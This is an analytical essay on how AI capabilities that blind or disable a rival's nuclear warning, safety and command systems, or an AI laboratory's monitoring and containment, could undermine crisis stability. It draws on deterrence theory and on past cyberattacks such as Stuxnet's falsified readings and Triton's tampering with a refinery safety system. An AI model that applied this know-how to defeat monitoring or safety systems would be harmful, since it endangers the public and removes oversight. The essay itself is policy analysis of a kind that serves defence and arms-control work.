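# AI capabilities that could disable an adversary's monitoring, safety or response systems, and their effect on crisis stability

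## Crisis stability and the systems it depends on

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis would gain by attacking first or fears that the other would. Strategists developed the idea in the 1950s for nuclear-armed states. Stability depends on the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the procedures that keep weapons from going off by mistake, and the forces and communications a state needs to strike back, as much as on intentions. If an AI system could disable any of a rival's systems of this kind, its owner might come to think an attack less dangerous, and the rival might fear that it was about to lose the means to answer one. Such a capability could be software that breaks into a warning network, analysis that finds hidden missile submarines, or sabotage of a competitor's AI programme.

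### Deterrence and the survival of forces

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect consequences it will not accept. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) distinguish threats of punishment, which promise to hurt the attacker in return, from threats of denial, which promise to stop the attack from succeeding. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, so it depends on the attacker believing that retaliation would follow. A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens an exchange. Strategists worry most about counterforce first strikes, which target the enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing such an attack.

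Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), which *Foreign Affairs* printed in January 1959, lists six things a retaliating force must do: operate in peacetime at bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failure at any one of these is enough to make the force useless. Most Western commentators in the late 1950s assumed that two nuclear arsenals would simply cancel each other out, which Wohlstetter thought badly wrong. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had argued that even a state with ten thousand missiles would be insane to attack one with ten bombers.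 Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombers would get through. Even if they were dispersed to ten sites, each in a shelter that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, the chance of one surviving the attack was about one in a million.

According to Francis Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the economist Thomas Schelling acknowledged Wohlstetter's paper as a profound influence. Schelling turned the point into a general test in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He held that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Counting weapons is therefore a poor guide to stability, since two hundred bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand with a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

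Schelling also gives illustrative arithmetic for missiles. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. A footnote adds that this assumes the attacker fires everything at once, or cannot tell between salvos which missiles it has already hit. If it can tell, and fires in salvos, the last figure falls to about 1,400, because it wastes no shots on destroyed silos. The defender's safety in this example depends partly on the attacker not knowing which missiles have survived, which is one reason better sensing and faster analysis matter so much to crisis stability. The arithmetic also assumes that the attacker has to destroy missiles one by one. An attack that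 blocked the order to retaliate, Wohlstetter's hurdle of communicating the decision, would defeat all of them at once.

### Crisis, arms-race and strategic stability

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described stability as requiring that neither side be tempted to launch a deliberate surprise attack and that both be immune to false alarms. That immunity matters because a government that expects to lose its forces if it waits has little time to check whether a warning is real. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side's fear increased the other's.

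Arms-race stability concerns a longer period than crisis stability. It holds when neither side has a strong reason to build more or different weapons in response to what the other is building. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, a short explainer by a graduate student, gives the standard example of instability: Britain's launch of the first dreadnought battleship in the 1900s, which set off a naval race with Germany that lasted until the First World War.

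Crisis stability can exist without arms race stability, and vice versa, though people often conflate the two. On Schelling's missile arithmetic, a build-up on both sides can make a first strike harder, so an arms race can make crises safer. Conversely, two states might stop building at a point where each could disarm the other by moving first, which would make their next crisis extremely dangerous.

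Strategic stability is a broader and looser term than crisis stability. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies says it exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Other writers also include arms races. RAND analysts defined a further variant, first-strike stability, as the likelihood that no one will conduct a nuclear first strike over some period, such as the next hundred years. An AI capability could disturb any of these forms of stability, but crisis stability is the most urgent worry because the threatened side has no time during a crisis to repair disabled systems.

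### Monitoring, safety and response

A state in a crisis relies on three functions that an adversary might try to disable. Monitoring capacity is the sensors, networks and people a state uses to learn what is happening to it or what a rival is doing. A safety system is equipment or a procedure that prevents an accident or brings a dangerous process to a safe stop. Response capacity is the ability to act after an attack or accident, by retaliating, repairing damage or halting the cause. All three are also found in many non-nuclear settings.

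| Function | Nuclear forces | Civil infrastructure | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Satellites and radars that detect a missile launch | Instruments that show grid operators the state of their network | Logs and tests that show a laboratory what its models are doing |
| Safety | Controls that prevent accidental or unauthorised launch | Automatic shutdown equipment at a chemical plant | The isolated environment that confines a model under test |
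| Response | Surviving submarines and the links that carry orders to them | Crews and spare transformers that restore power | The means to halt a training run or cut off a model's access |

The loss of response capacity is closest to the classical problem of crisis stability, since a state that cannot retaliate cannot deter by punishment. The loss of monitoring affects stability less directly. A government whose warning systems fail still has its missiles, but it must judge why the systems failed, and a technical fault can look the same as the start of an attack for the first few minutes.

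Safety systems get less attention in writing on deterrence, perhaps because disabling one does not disarm anybody, but they matter in a crisis. The roundtable *Introduction* retells an example from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear tripped the perimeter alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and alerts spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm that meant war had begun sounded by mistake. An officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off, because there was a little time and another source of information. An attacker who removed either would have made war more likely.

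### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems that warn of attack, support decisions about using nuclear weapons and carry orders to the forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns to it: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out or cancelling orders, and preventing unauthorised use) and force management (keeping weapons and crews ready). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that US NC3 consists of about 250 ground, space and airborne systems, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that sustaining and modernising it will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

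In the American warning system, the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere then track the missile in mid-flight. Another system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, combines the reports. It draws on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so a fault in one type of sensor should not be enough to cause a false confirmation of an attack. The military calls this practice dual phenomenology.

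The assessment goes to the president and senior military leaders, who confer through command posts. The main one is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, runs another in Omaha, and the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can take over if an attack destroys the command posts on the ground. According to a Department of Defense handbook, the president hears about the likely military results and the diplomatic and legal consequences, takes advice, and may consult allies. If he orders a strike, the command posts transmit it as an Emergency Action Message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. The message can travel by land line, cable or hardened communications satellite, or through the E-6B, an aircraft that relays orders to submarines.

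An intercontinental missile from Russia can arrive in under thirty minutes. Under a policy of launch on warning, a government would fire before the warheads landed, so it would have to complete the whole sequence from warning to launch in that time.

As Cortino and Murphy explain, the system has to meet an "always/never" requirement: it must always be able to carry out a valid presidential order, and must never allow a launch that is accidental or lacks presidential authority. In the terms used above, "always" is response capacity and "never" is a safety system, and arrangements that strengthen one can weaken the other. For example, pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, makes retaliation more certain but also makes unauthorised use more likely. A state that doubts it could carry out a launch order therefore has a reason to relax its safeguards,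 so an adversary that creates this doubt could lead the state to weaken them without attacking the safeguards themselves.

The nuclear command-and-control system grew piece by piece over decades, and part of its traffic runs over commercial infrastructure. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that a very large number of networks and sensors outside the formal system feed into it or could connect to it. Each connection is a possible way in for an attacker. But the system's size and variety also protect it, because an attacker would have to defeat several kinds of sensor, several command posts and several communication paths at nearly the same moment to disable it. Experts disagree about how much of the system would survive a real attack, and much of the evidence that could settle the question is secret.

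### AI inside a command system and AI against one

Most public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons is about the errors a state's own AI might make when sorting warning data or suggesting options. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, describes how a small error could pass from one connected model to another while operators under stress trust the machine too much. He sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures, but thinks AI will almost certainly spread through neighbouring systems.

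Automation of this sort is older than modern AI. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

Official promises mostly address this internal risk. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop". A state could honour both commitments and still build AI to blind a rival's satellites or track its submarines.

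When a state uses AI against a rival's systems, the danger comes from the AI working as intended, or from the rival's belief that it would. Shanahan writes that AI able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines or mobile launchers would erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate, and so increase the incentive to strike first. The roundtable *Introduction* describes how cyber operations could cut nuclear forces off from their commanders or corrupt the information that reaches them. Both sources present these scenarios as possibilities.

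The *Introduction* also reports a worry that an attacker might expect a rival to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack badly damaged the rival's nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defence officials have said that an attack on American NC3 would be highly escalatory. Jones (2024) warns that the target of such an operation may prepare nuclear as well as conventional responses. An attacker that expected a government that thinks this way to hesitate could start the war it hoped to avoid.

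The risk of errors by a state's own AI partly overlaps with the risk of attack by a rival's. AI inside a command system gives an adversary something new to deceive, and fear of attack gives a state a motive to automate its response. The two risks still call for different remedies, because better testing and human control can reduce a state's own errors but do little to reassure it about a rival's capabilities.

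The first question is whether such capabilities would destabilise a crisis. The roundtable *Introduction* allows that the same technologies could stabilise one, for instance by securing command networks or helping leaders distinguish real signals from noise. The second question is how to assess a particular capability when its effect depends on who holds it and what it is for. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) describes the same difficulty with reconnaissance satellites, which might warn a defender or supply targets to an attacker, with a balance between the two uses that could change within a year. The third question is which analogies from nuclear deterrence apply to software that its owner can copy, conceal and revise, and whose target may be a power grid or an AI laboratory that has no missiles to retaliate with.

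## How a threat to retaliation creates a reason to strike first

Whether a disabling capability would destabilise a crisis depends partly on how one side's fear of attack increases the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling found that these fears do not always amplify each other, and that whether they do depends largely on warning systems.

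### The burglar and the spiral of fear

Schelling begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to fire first. The householder can follow this reasoning, so he also has a reason to fire first. Two states with vulnerable forces are in a similar position. Neither wants a war, but each might attack because it thinks the other is about to attack out of fear.

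A small temptation to strike first does not always grow as each side guesses what the other will do. Schelling tested this with a simple game in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering such an attack −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has any reason to attack an opponent it trusts. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and let both sides know the figures. When the chance is the same for both, attacking becomes the better choice once it exceeds 0.5. At 0.2, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 0.8, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

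In this game, when both sides' chances are below the limit, each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack, so mutual suspicion does not lead to an attack. If only one side's chance is above the limit, the other side attacks in self-defence, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too.

The spiral appears once fear makes a side more likely to attack by mistake. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, and the burglar, seeing this, becomes more frightened too. In Schelling's military version, the mistakes come from a warning system, which can miss a real attack or report a false one. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will require less evidence before it fires, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch on a false alarm. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival also requires less evidence, which increases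 the danger to the first government.

This process may stabilize or keep escalating, depending on the numbers. Even if it stabilizes, both sides are more likely to start a war by accident than if they had agreed to be slower to fire. Such an agreement is hard to check because it concerns how officers will interpret future warnings.

If an AI system blinded some of a rival's sensors, the rival would have to accept more false alarms to keep the same chance of detecting a real attack. A false alarm could lead the rival to launch by mistake, and the likely target would be the AI system's owner.

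### The threshold for striking first

A simpler rule applies when the capability threatens a state's ability to retaliate. Suppose the state expects to lose C1 if it strikes first, C2 if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. If the probability that the rival will attack is p, the expected loss from waiting is p × C2. A state that wants to minimize its expected loss will therefore strike first when p exceeds C1/C2. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calls this threshold the "critical risk".

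Suppose two states, A and B, both have secure nuclear forces. For illustration, say each would lose 100 if the other struck first, 90 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. Striking first would reduce the loss only slightly because the victim could still retaliate with almost everything it had. Each state's threshold is therefore 0.9, meaning it would strike first only if it thought the other was more than 90% likely to be about to strike.

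Now A acquires an AI capability that could stop most of B's retaliation, perhaps by cutting the links that carry orders to B's missiles. A's loss from striking first falls to 30, and its threshold falls to 0.3. If A puts the chance of an attack by B at 0.2, its expected loss is still lower from waiting than from striking, 20 against 30. But the margin in favour of waiting has fallen from 70 to 10. Ellsberg treated this margin as a measure of how much could go wrong before deterrence failed.

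B's threshold stays at 0.9 because A's own forces are as secure as they were. But B has reason to raise its estimate of p, because it knows that A would now strike on much weaker suspicion. If B's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, B still does better by waiting, but it will probably take precautions. Sending submarines to sea makes B's forces harder to disable. If that raised A's C1 from 30 to 60, A's threshold would double to 0.6. But adopting launch on warning, or giving commanders advance authority to fire, makes an attack by B more likely and so raises A's estimate of p towards its threshold.

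In this example, the state with the new capability is therefore more likely to strike first, and it may do so because of fears that its own capability created. If B became sure that A was going to attack, B's estimate would pass 0.9 and B would also try to strike first.

Schelling concluded that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

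Ellsberg applied his framework to American plans to place unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. These would add little to retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them. But they would make an American first strike more effective and its consequences for the Soviet Union worse, so both sides' thresholds would fall. The example above simplifies by holding B's C2 at 100. If C2 were 120 for an attack that also removed B's ability to retaliate, B's threshold would drop to 0.75.

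Ellsberg also considered the loss a state expects even without a nuclear war, for instance because it is losing a conventional one. If that loss is C0, the threshold becomes (C1 − C0)/(C2 − C0). With C0 at 20, A's threshold is 0.875 before it acquires the capability and 0.125 afterwards. If C0 is above 30, A would do better to strike once it has the capability, even if it was certain that B would never attack. A capability that looks tolerable in peacetime could therefore become dangerous if its owner were losing a conventional war.

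### An index of first-strike stability

RAND's 1989 report *First-Strike Stability*, by Glenn Kent and David Thaler, combines the two sides' ratios into a single index, the American C1/C2 multiplied by the Soviet C1/C2. The index equals 1 when neither side can reduce its losses by striking first, and 0 when at least one side could strike first without suffering any losses. Kent explained the method again in his 2008 memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*.

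Kent and Thaler measured cost as the share of a country's own population, industry and other valued assets destroyed, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's that survived. If each side destroyed 70% of what the other valued, each would have a cost of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79. The second term reflects an assumption that governments in a nuclear war would care about damaging the enemy, but less than they would care about protecting themselves.

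Treating the losses in the example as costs of this kind gives the following illustrative scores.

| Case | A's C1/C2 | B's C1/C2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have secure forces | 90/100 = 0.9 | 90/100 = 0.9 | 0.81 |
| A can stop most of B's retaliation | 30/100 = 0.3 | 90/100 = 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Both sides can stop most of the other's retaliation | 30/100 = 0.3 | 30/100 = 0.3 | 0.09 |
| A's capability works equally well if B strikes first | 30/30 = 1.0 | 90/100 = 0.9 | 0.90 |

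The index is higher in the last row than in the second, even though A's capability is stronger, because A no longer gains anything by striking first. Kent found the same pattern when he applied the index to missile defence. If one superpower had very strong defences and the other had none, the index was high, because the defended side would suffer little and the other side a great deal whoever struck first. The index was lowest when both had moderate defences, good enough to stop a weakened retaliation but not a full attack. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences would generally erode stability.

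A high score therefore doesn't guarantee the weaker side's safety. In the fourth case, A doesn't need to rush, but it could threaten B almost at will. The partial capabilities in the second and third rows create the pressure to act quickly, and they are also the kind a state might plausibly obtain first.

The index has no term for p, so it cannot give the probability of war, and Kent used it mainly to compare sets of forces. It also doesn't show which state has the advantage, since two states with ratios of about 0.52 each would score the same 0.27 as A and B. Ellsberg suggested that mutual fear matters most when both thresholds are low, which would make a spiral more likely in the symmetrical case.

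*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting the American and Soviet arsenals would do little for stability, and might reduce it, unless the two sides also based their remaining weapons more safely. This fits Schelling's point that the number of weapons is a poor guide to stability.

### When a state can back down

The threshold rule allows a state only to strike or to wait. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argued that this line of thinking focuses too narrowly on the advantage of striking first. He accepted that a first strike might seem the least bad option to a government that thought war likely enough, even if it expected terrible retaliation. But he described games that stay completely stable even though each side would do better to strike first than second. Four general conditions together ensure that stability, and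 the size of the first-strike advantage is only one of several interacting factors behind it.

If A can also back down, the example shows how an advantage can exist without leading to war. Suppose A can end the crisis and the danger of attack by making a concession that means a loss of 20. Striking first would mean a loss of 30, so A never strikes. It waits while p is below 0.2 and concedes if p rises further. If conceding would mean a loss of 50, striking is the smaller loss and the old threshold of 0.3 applies again.

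Before A had the capability, it would have preferred any concession that meant a loss of less than 90 to striking first. Now it prefers only concessions that mean a loss of less than 30. The capability has made A less willing to compromise, while B would still rather concede almost anything than fight, so a crisis between them might end with B giving way and no war. This is one reason a state might want such a capability.

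A government can escape the pressure to strike first by making a concession, but only if it believes the concession will remove the danger. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has nothing to gain by giving way. In a fast crisis, with communications failing, a government may also be unable to tell its rival that it has conceded.

I think Powell's result defeats the claim that a first-strike advantage makes war inevitable.

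 It leaves standing the weaker claim that a larger advantage makes war more likely when neither side can afford to give way.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Besides its military losses, a government that started a nuclear war could expect to lose allies and support at home. It would also be breaking the nuclear taboo, the widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is illegitimate whatever the military advantage. If A counted these consequences as a further loss of 40, its total loss from striking first would be 70 and its threshold 0.7. The taboo probably applies less strongly to a cyberattack that kills nobody, so it may do little to deter a state from starting a disarming attack with one.

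The example also treats C1 as a single number. An expected loss of 30 could mean a certain loss of 30, or a 70% chance of escaping unharmed and a 30% chance of losing 100. Ellsberg's utilities can reflect a decision-maker's attitude to such gambles, but a simple count of casualties cannot. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, noted that political leaders care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. Such leaders might refuse the gamble even if the average loss looked acceptable.

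Diminishing returns also limit how much an attacker gains from partial success. On the curves in Kent's memoir, 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80% of what the United States valued and 55% of what the Soviet Union valued, and each additional weapon did less damage than the one before. Halving the number of retaliating weapons would therefore reduce the damage by less than half. A capability has to stop nearly all of a large arsenal before C1 falls very far, and how close AI could come to that is a separate empirical question.

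Davis's main objection was that leaders in a nuclear crisis may not calculate at all. He wrote short scenarios that ended in a decision to strike first, compared them with research on errors of judgement, and sorted the lines of reasoning that led to the decision. Most involved desperation or fatalism. A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable, or that striking first offered the only chance of survival, however small. People under this kind of stress may reject one option because of its worst case, then choose another because of its best case. Davis acknowledged that nobody can validate models of this reasoning against real nuclear decisions, so he could identify ways a leader might go wrong but not how often that would happen.

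He also saw some reason for optimism, because political leaders are rarely overawed by technical military calculations, many seek a range of advice, and staff procedures can restrain rash judgements. These safeguards need time and working communications, and an attack on a command network could remove both. The sudden loss of contact might also persuade a frightened leader that the final attack had begun.

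### Preemption and prevention

The threshold rule describes preemption, in which a state attacks because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent. Prevention means attacking now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. *The Advantage of Moving First Versus a First-Mover Advantage* makes a similar distinction between an enemy that seems about to attack and a less immediate threat, and adds that people sometimes count attacking in either case as self-defence.

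A state may have a motive for preventive action before the capability it fears exists. Suppose B believes that A's project, once complete, would add 0.2 to the probability of an attack that would cause B a loss of 100. The project then represents an expected loss of 20 to B, even if B sees no danger of attack today. Stopping it with a nuclear first strike that would lead to a loss of 90 for B would make no sense, but sabotage that would lead to a loss of 5 would look worthwhile, provided that it worked and A did not escalate. States are therefore more tempted to act preventively when they have limited means that would do them little harm.

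The owner of a capability can have a preventive motive too. If A expects B to repair the weakness within a few months, A will soon lose its advantage, and it may be tempted to act even if its estimate of p is below 0.3.

B can weaken A's reason for preemption by showing that it is not preparing to attack, for example by keeping its bombers on the ground. This does little to weaken A's reason for prevention, because even if B is peaceful today, it may be dangerous once its position has improved.

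## Past attacks on monitoring, safety and response systems

A state that fears a rival's future strength will find sabotage appealing only if it is likely to work and unlikely to start a war. Several cyberattacks since 2007 provide some evidence on both points, because investigators have described what the attackers disabled, how long it stayed disabled, and how the victims recovered.

An attack can stop a monitoring, safety or response system from working (loss), make it too slow to be useful (delay), make it give wrong information while it seems to work (falsification), or leave its owner unable to tell whether it is working or why it failed (doubt). A government that loses a warning satellite at least knows that it has lost coverage, while one that receives false readings may stay calm until it is too late. An hour's delay is a nuisance to a power company, but an intercontinental missile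 can reach its target in less time than that. Doubt forces leaders to guess, and if they are frightened they may assume the worst.

### Falsified readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the control equipment of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The plant's centrifuges break if they spin too fast. Stuxnet changed their speed while replaying earlier readings, which kept the operators from noticing the damage, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) add in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that it switched off the warnings and safety controls meant to alert operators to a change of speed. An earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, also took over the monitoring system. According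 to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious.

United Nations inspectors were the first outsiders to see signs of trouble at Natanz. *'Iranian nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet'*, an Associated Press report in The Jerusalem Post, describes how their cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but these machines could fail at a rate of 10% a year in normal use, so ordinary failures could explain the breakages. Even after security researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010, Albright and colleagues could not rule out faulty manufacture, or confirm that Natanz used the exact equipment the malware was written to attack.

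The plant's output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking, though it stayed well below what the machines were designed to produce. In a later analysis reported by Dawn, the same experts judged that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare centrifuges. Iran limited the damage by shutting down many machines.

Iran played the attack down. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", and the head of the country's atomic energy organisation claimed that vigilance had prevented any harm. Iran is not known to have responded militarily, although many commentators saw later Iranian cyberattacks on American banks as retaliation.

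### Delayed recovery in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors by opening breakers at more than 50 substations. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), operators at one company watched their cursors move by themselves. The attackers concentrated on slowing the repair and did not try to hide the blackout. They disabled the equipment that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, cut backup power to data centres and telephone systems, and wiped computers. A flood of calls also kept customers from reaching one company's call centre for three hours.

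The companies sent engineers to work the substations by hand and restored power within six hours. More than two months later, they still could not operate the breakers remotely, so they would have been less able to respond to a second attack during those months.

The attackers had probably first gained access in May 2014, 575 days before the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory identified 34 signs of the intrusion that staff had a good chance of noticing during that time. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. The two countries were already in conflict in eastern Ukraine, so it is hard to judge whether the attack led to escalation, but no separate military response to the blackout is known.

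### Doubt about a safety system in Saudi Arabia

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that this separate equipment can halt a process. In 2017, attackers placed malware now called Triton in the safety system of the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. The malware allowed them to replace the instructions that controlled the system.

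Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) describes two shutdowns. On 2 June the malware accidentally stopped one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant a week later, so the attackers stayed in the network for another two months. On 4 August six controllers shut the plant down again, this time for ten days, losing about $938,000 in revenue. The safety system had compared the software on its duplicate processors, found a mismatch and brought the refinery to a safe stop. The cause became fully clear only in November, when the industrial security company Dragos published its analysis. Dragos believed the attack could have caused major damage and deaths.

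The duplicate processors protected the refinery but did not show the engineers why it had stopped, and in June the engineers mistook an attack for a fault. During a military crisis, a government might make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of treating an ordinary fault as the start of an attack. The public response to Triton was slow and limited. In 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware.

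### Lost communications at the start of an invasion

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat, cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The operators first noticed modems in Ukraine flooding the network with traffic. *Viasat Ukraine Case Study* reports that they were still forcing these modems offline when, less than two hours later, large numbers of other modems began to drop off the network and did not return. Recovery included shipping replacement modems to customers.

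The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and reports that Ukraine lost military communications. The importance of this loss is less clear. A Reuters headline listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* quoted a Ukrainian official on a "huge loss in communications", but the official later said satellite links had been a backup to land lines. The attack also spread to countries that were not at war, none of which responded with force.

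### Long preparation and limited effects

All four attacks took months or years to prepare and required detailed knowledge of particular equipment. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) noted that Triton was so closely tailored to its target that it probably posed no immediate threat to other customers of the same manufacturer. The victims recovered largely through physical work, by replacing machines, driving to substations or mailing out modems. None of the attacks permanently disabled the function it was aimed at.

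The need for long preparation helps explain Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that US agencies found inside the networks of American infrastructure operators. In 2024 the agencies described the intrusions as preparation for disruptive attacks during a major crisis or conflict. China denies involvement. No disruption is publicly known to have followed, so nobody can yet say how long a disruption would last or how operators would recover. But the access alone creates doubt about its purpose, which the intruders themselves may not have decided. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that analysts disagree over whether foreign malware in infrastructure is there for spying or for destruction.

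Lohn also finds that states have mostly responded to cyberattacks with cyberattacks of their own, or with arrests and sanctions. This is some evidence that sabotage need not start a war, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that threaten a state's survival, since none of the four victims lost the ability to defend itself. Lohn also suggests that cyber conflict may have stayed limited because it developed while the major rivals wanted to avoid escalation. An attack on nuclear warning networks during a war would be a much harder test of that restraint.

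### What AI changes for an attacker

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about its general character. He then asked how AI might affect each. He found no single answer and called his assessments preliminary.

AI will probably make attacks cheaper by doing work that now requires scarce experts, though the savings will depend on the attack. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes the security analyst Ralph Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it. Most of that money went into a version whose development required a working copy of the centrifuge system, running on real uranium gas. AI could help write such software but would do less to replace tests on real machines. An attacker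 in a crisis, who needs to stay hidden for days instead of years, could avoid much of this expense.

Speed could matter more than cost. A cyberattack that takes months to prepare is of little use to a government planning an invasion next week. Some analysts think Russia's cyber operations in 2022 achieved less than expected because the hackers had too little notice. If AI reduced preparation to days, many more military plans could include attacks on communications or warning systems. Lohn cautions that a campaign can go no faster than its slowest stage. Copying large amounts of data takes time no matter how good the software is, and attackers often move slowly to avoid detection.

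AI could also let an attacker run many operations at once, which would help most against a target with several backups. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has five separate communication links and an attacker has an 80% chance of cutting each. The chance of cutting all five is about 33%. With two independent attempts on each link, that chance rises to about 82%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a defender who detected one could warn the operators of the other links. More attempts also raise the risk of accidents. If each of the ten attempts had a 2% chance of causing serious unintended damage, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 18%.

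### Whether faster access would calm a crisis

Hackers can lose access to a network whenever the defender updates its software, which gives them a reason to use that access while they have it. Lohn calls this "use it or lose it" pressure and argues that AI could relieve it. An attacker confident of breaking in at short notice has less reason to plant malware early in a crisis, when the victim might discover it and take it for the start of an attack. The state in the earlier example that was tempted to act before its rival repaired a weakness could also wait, if it expected to find another weakness later.

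The argument depends on attackers finding new weaknesses at least as fast as defenders close old ones. Lohn acknowledges that AI may instead help defenders find and remove weaknesses sooner, which would put attackers under more pressure to act quickly.

Faster access could make attackers less hurried but defenders more afraid, and the threshold rule suggests that the defenders' fear can be dangerous too. Malware planted in advance gives a defender some chance of warning. If attacks needed no such preparation, a government that searched its networks and found nothing would have little reason to feel reassured. It would have to rely more on political signs and troop movements, which Lohn expects AI to speed up less.

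### What defenders gain

Defenders control their own networks, so they can decide what to connect, record what happens and use as much computing power as they can afford. An attacker inside the network has to work with little computing power or send data out, and risks discovery either way. Lohn expects these advantages to carry over to AI. He thinks small organisations that cannot hire enough skilled staff, including many infrastructure operators, could gain the most. AI could check their settings, investigate alerts around the clock and find flaws in the software they use. It could help less with repairs. Operators often take much longer to install an update than a developer takes to write it, because a power company, for example, cannot restart its control systems every time somebody finds a flaw.

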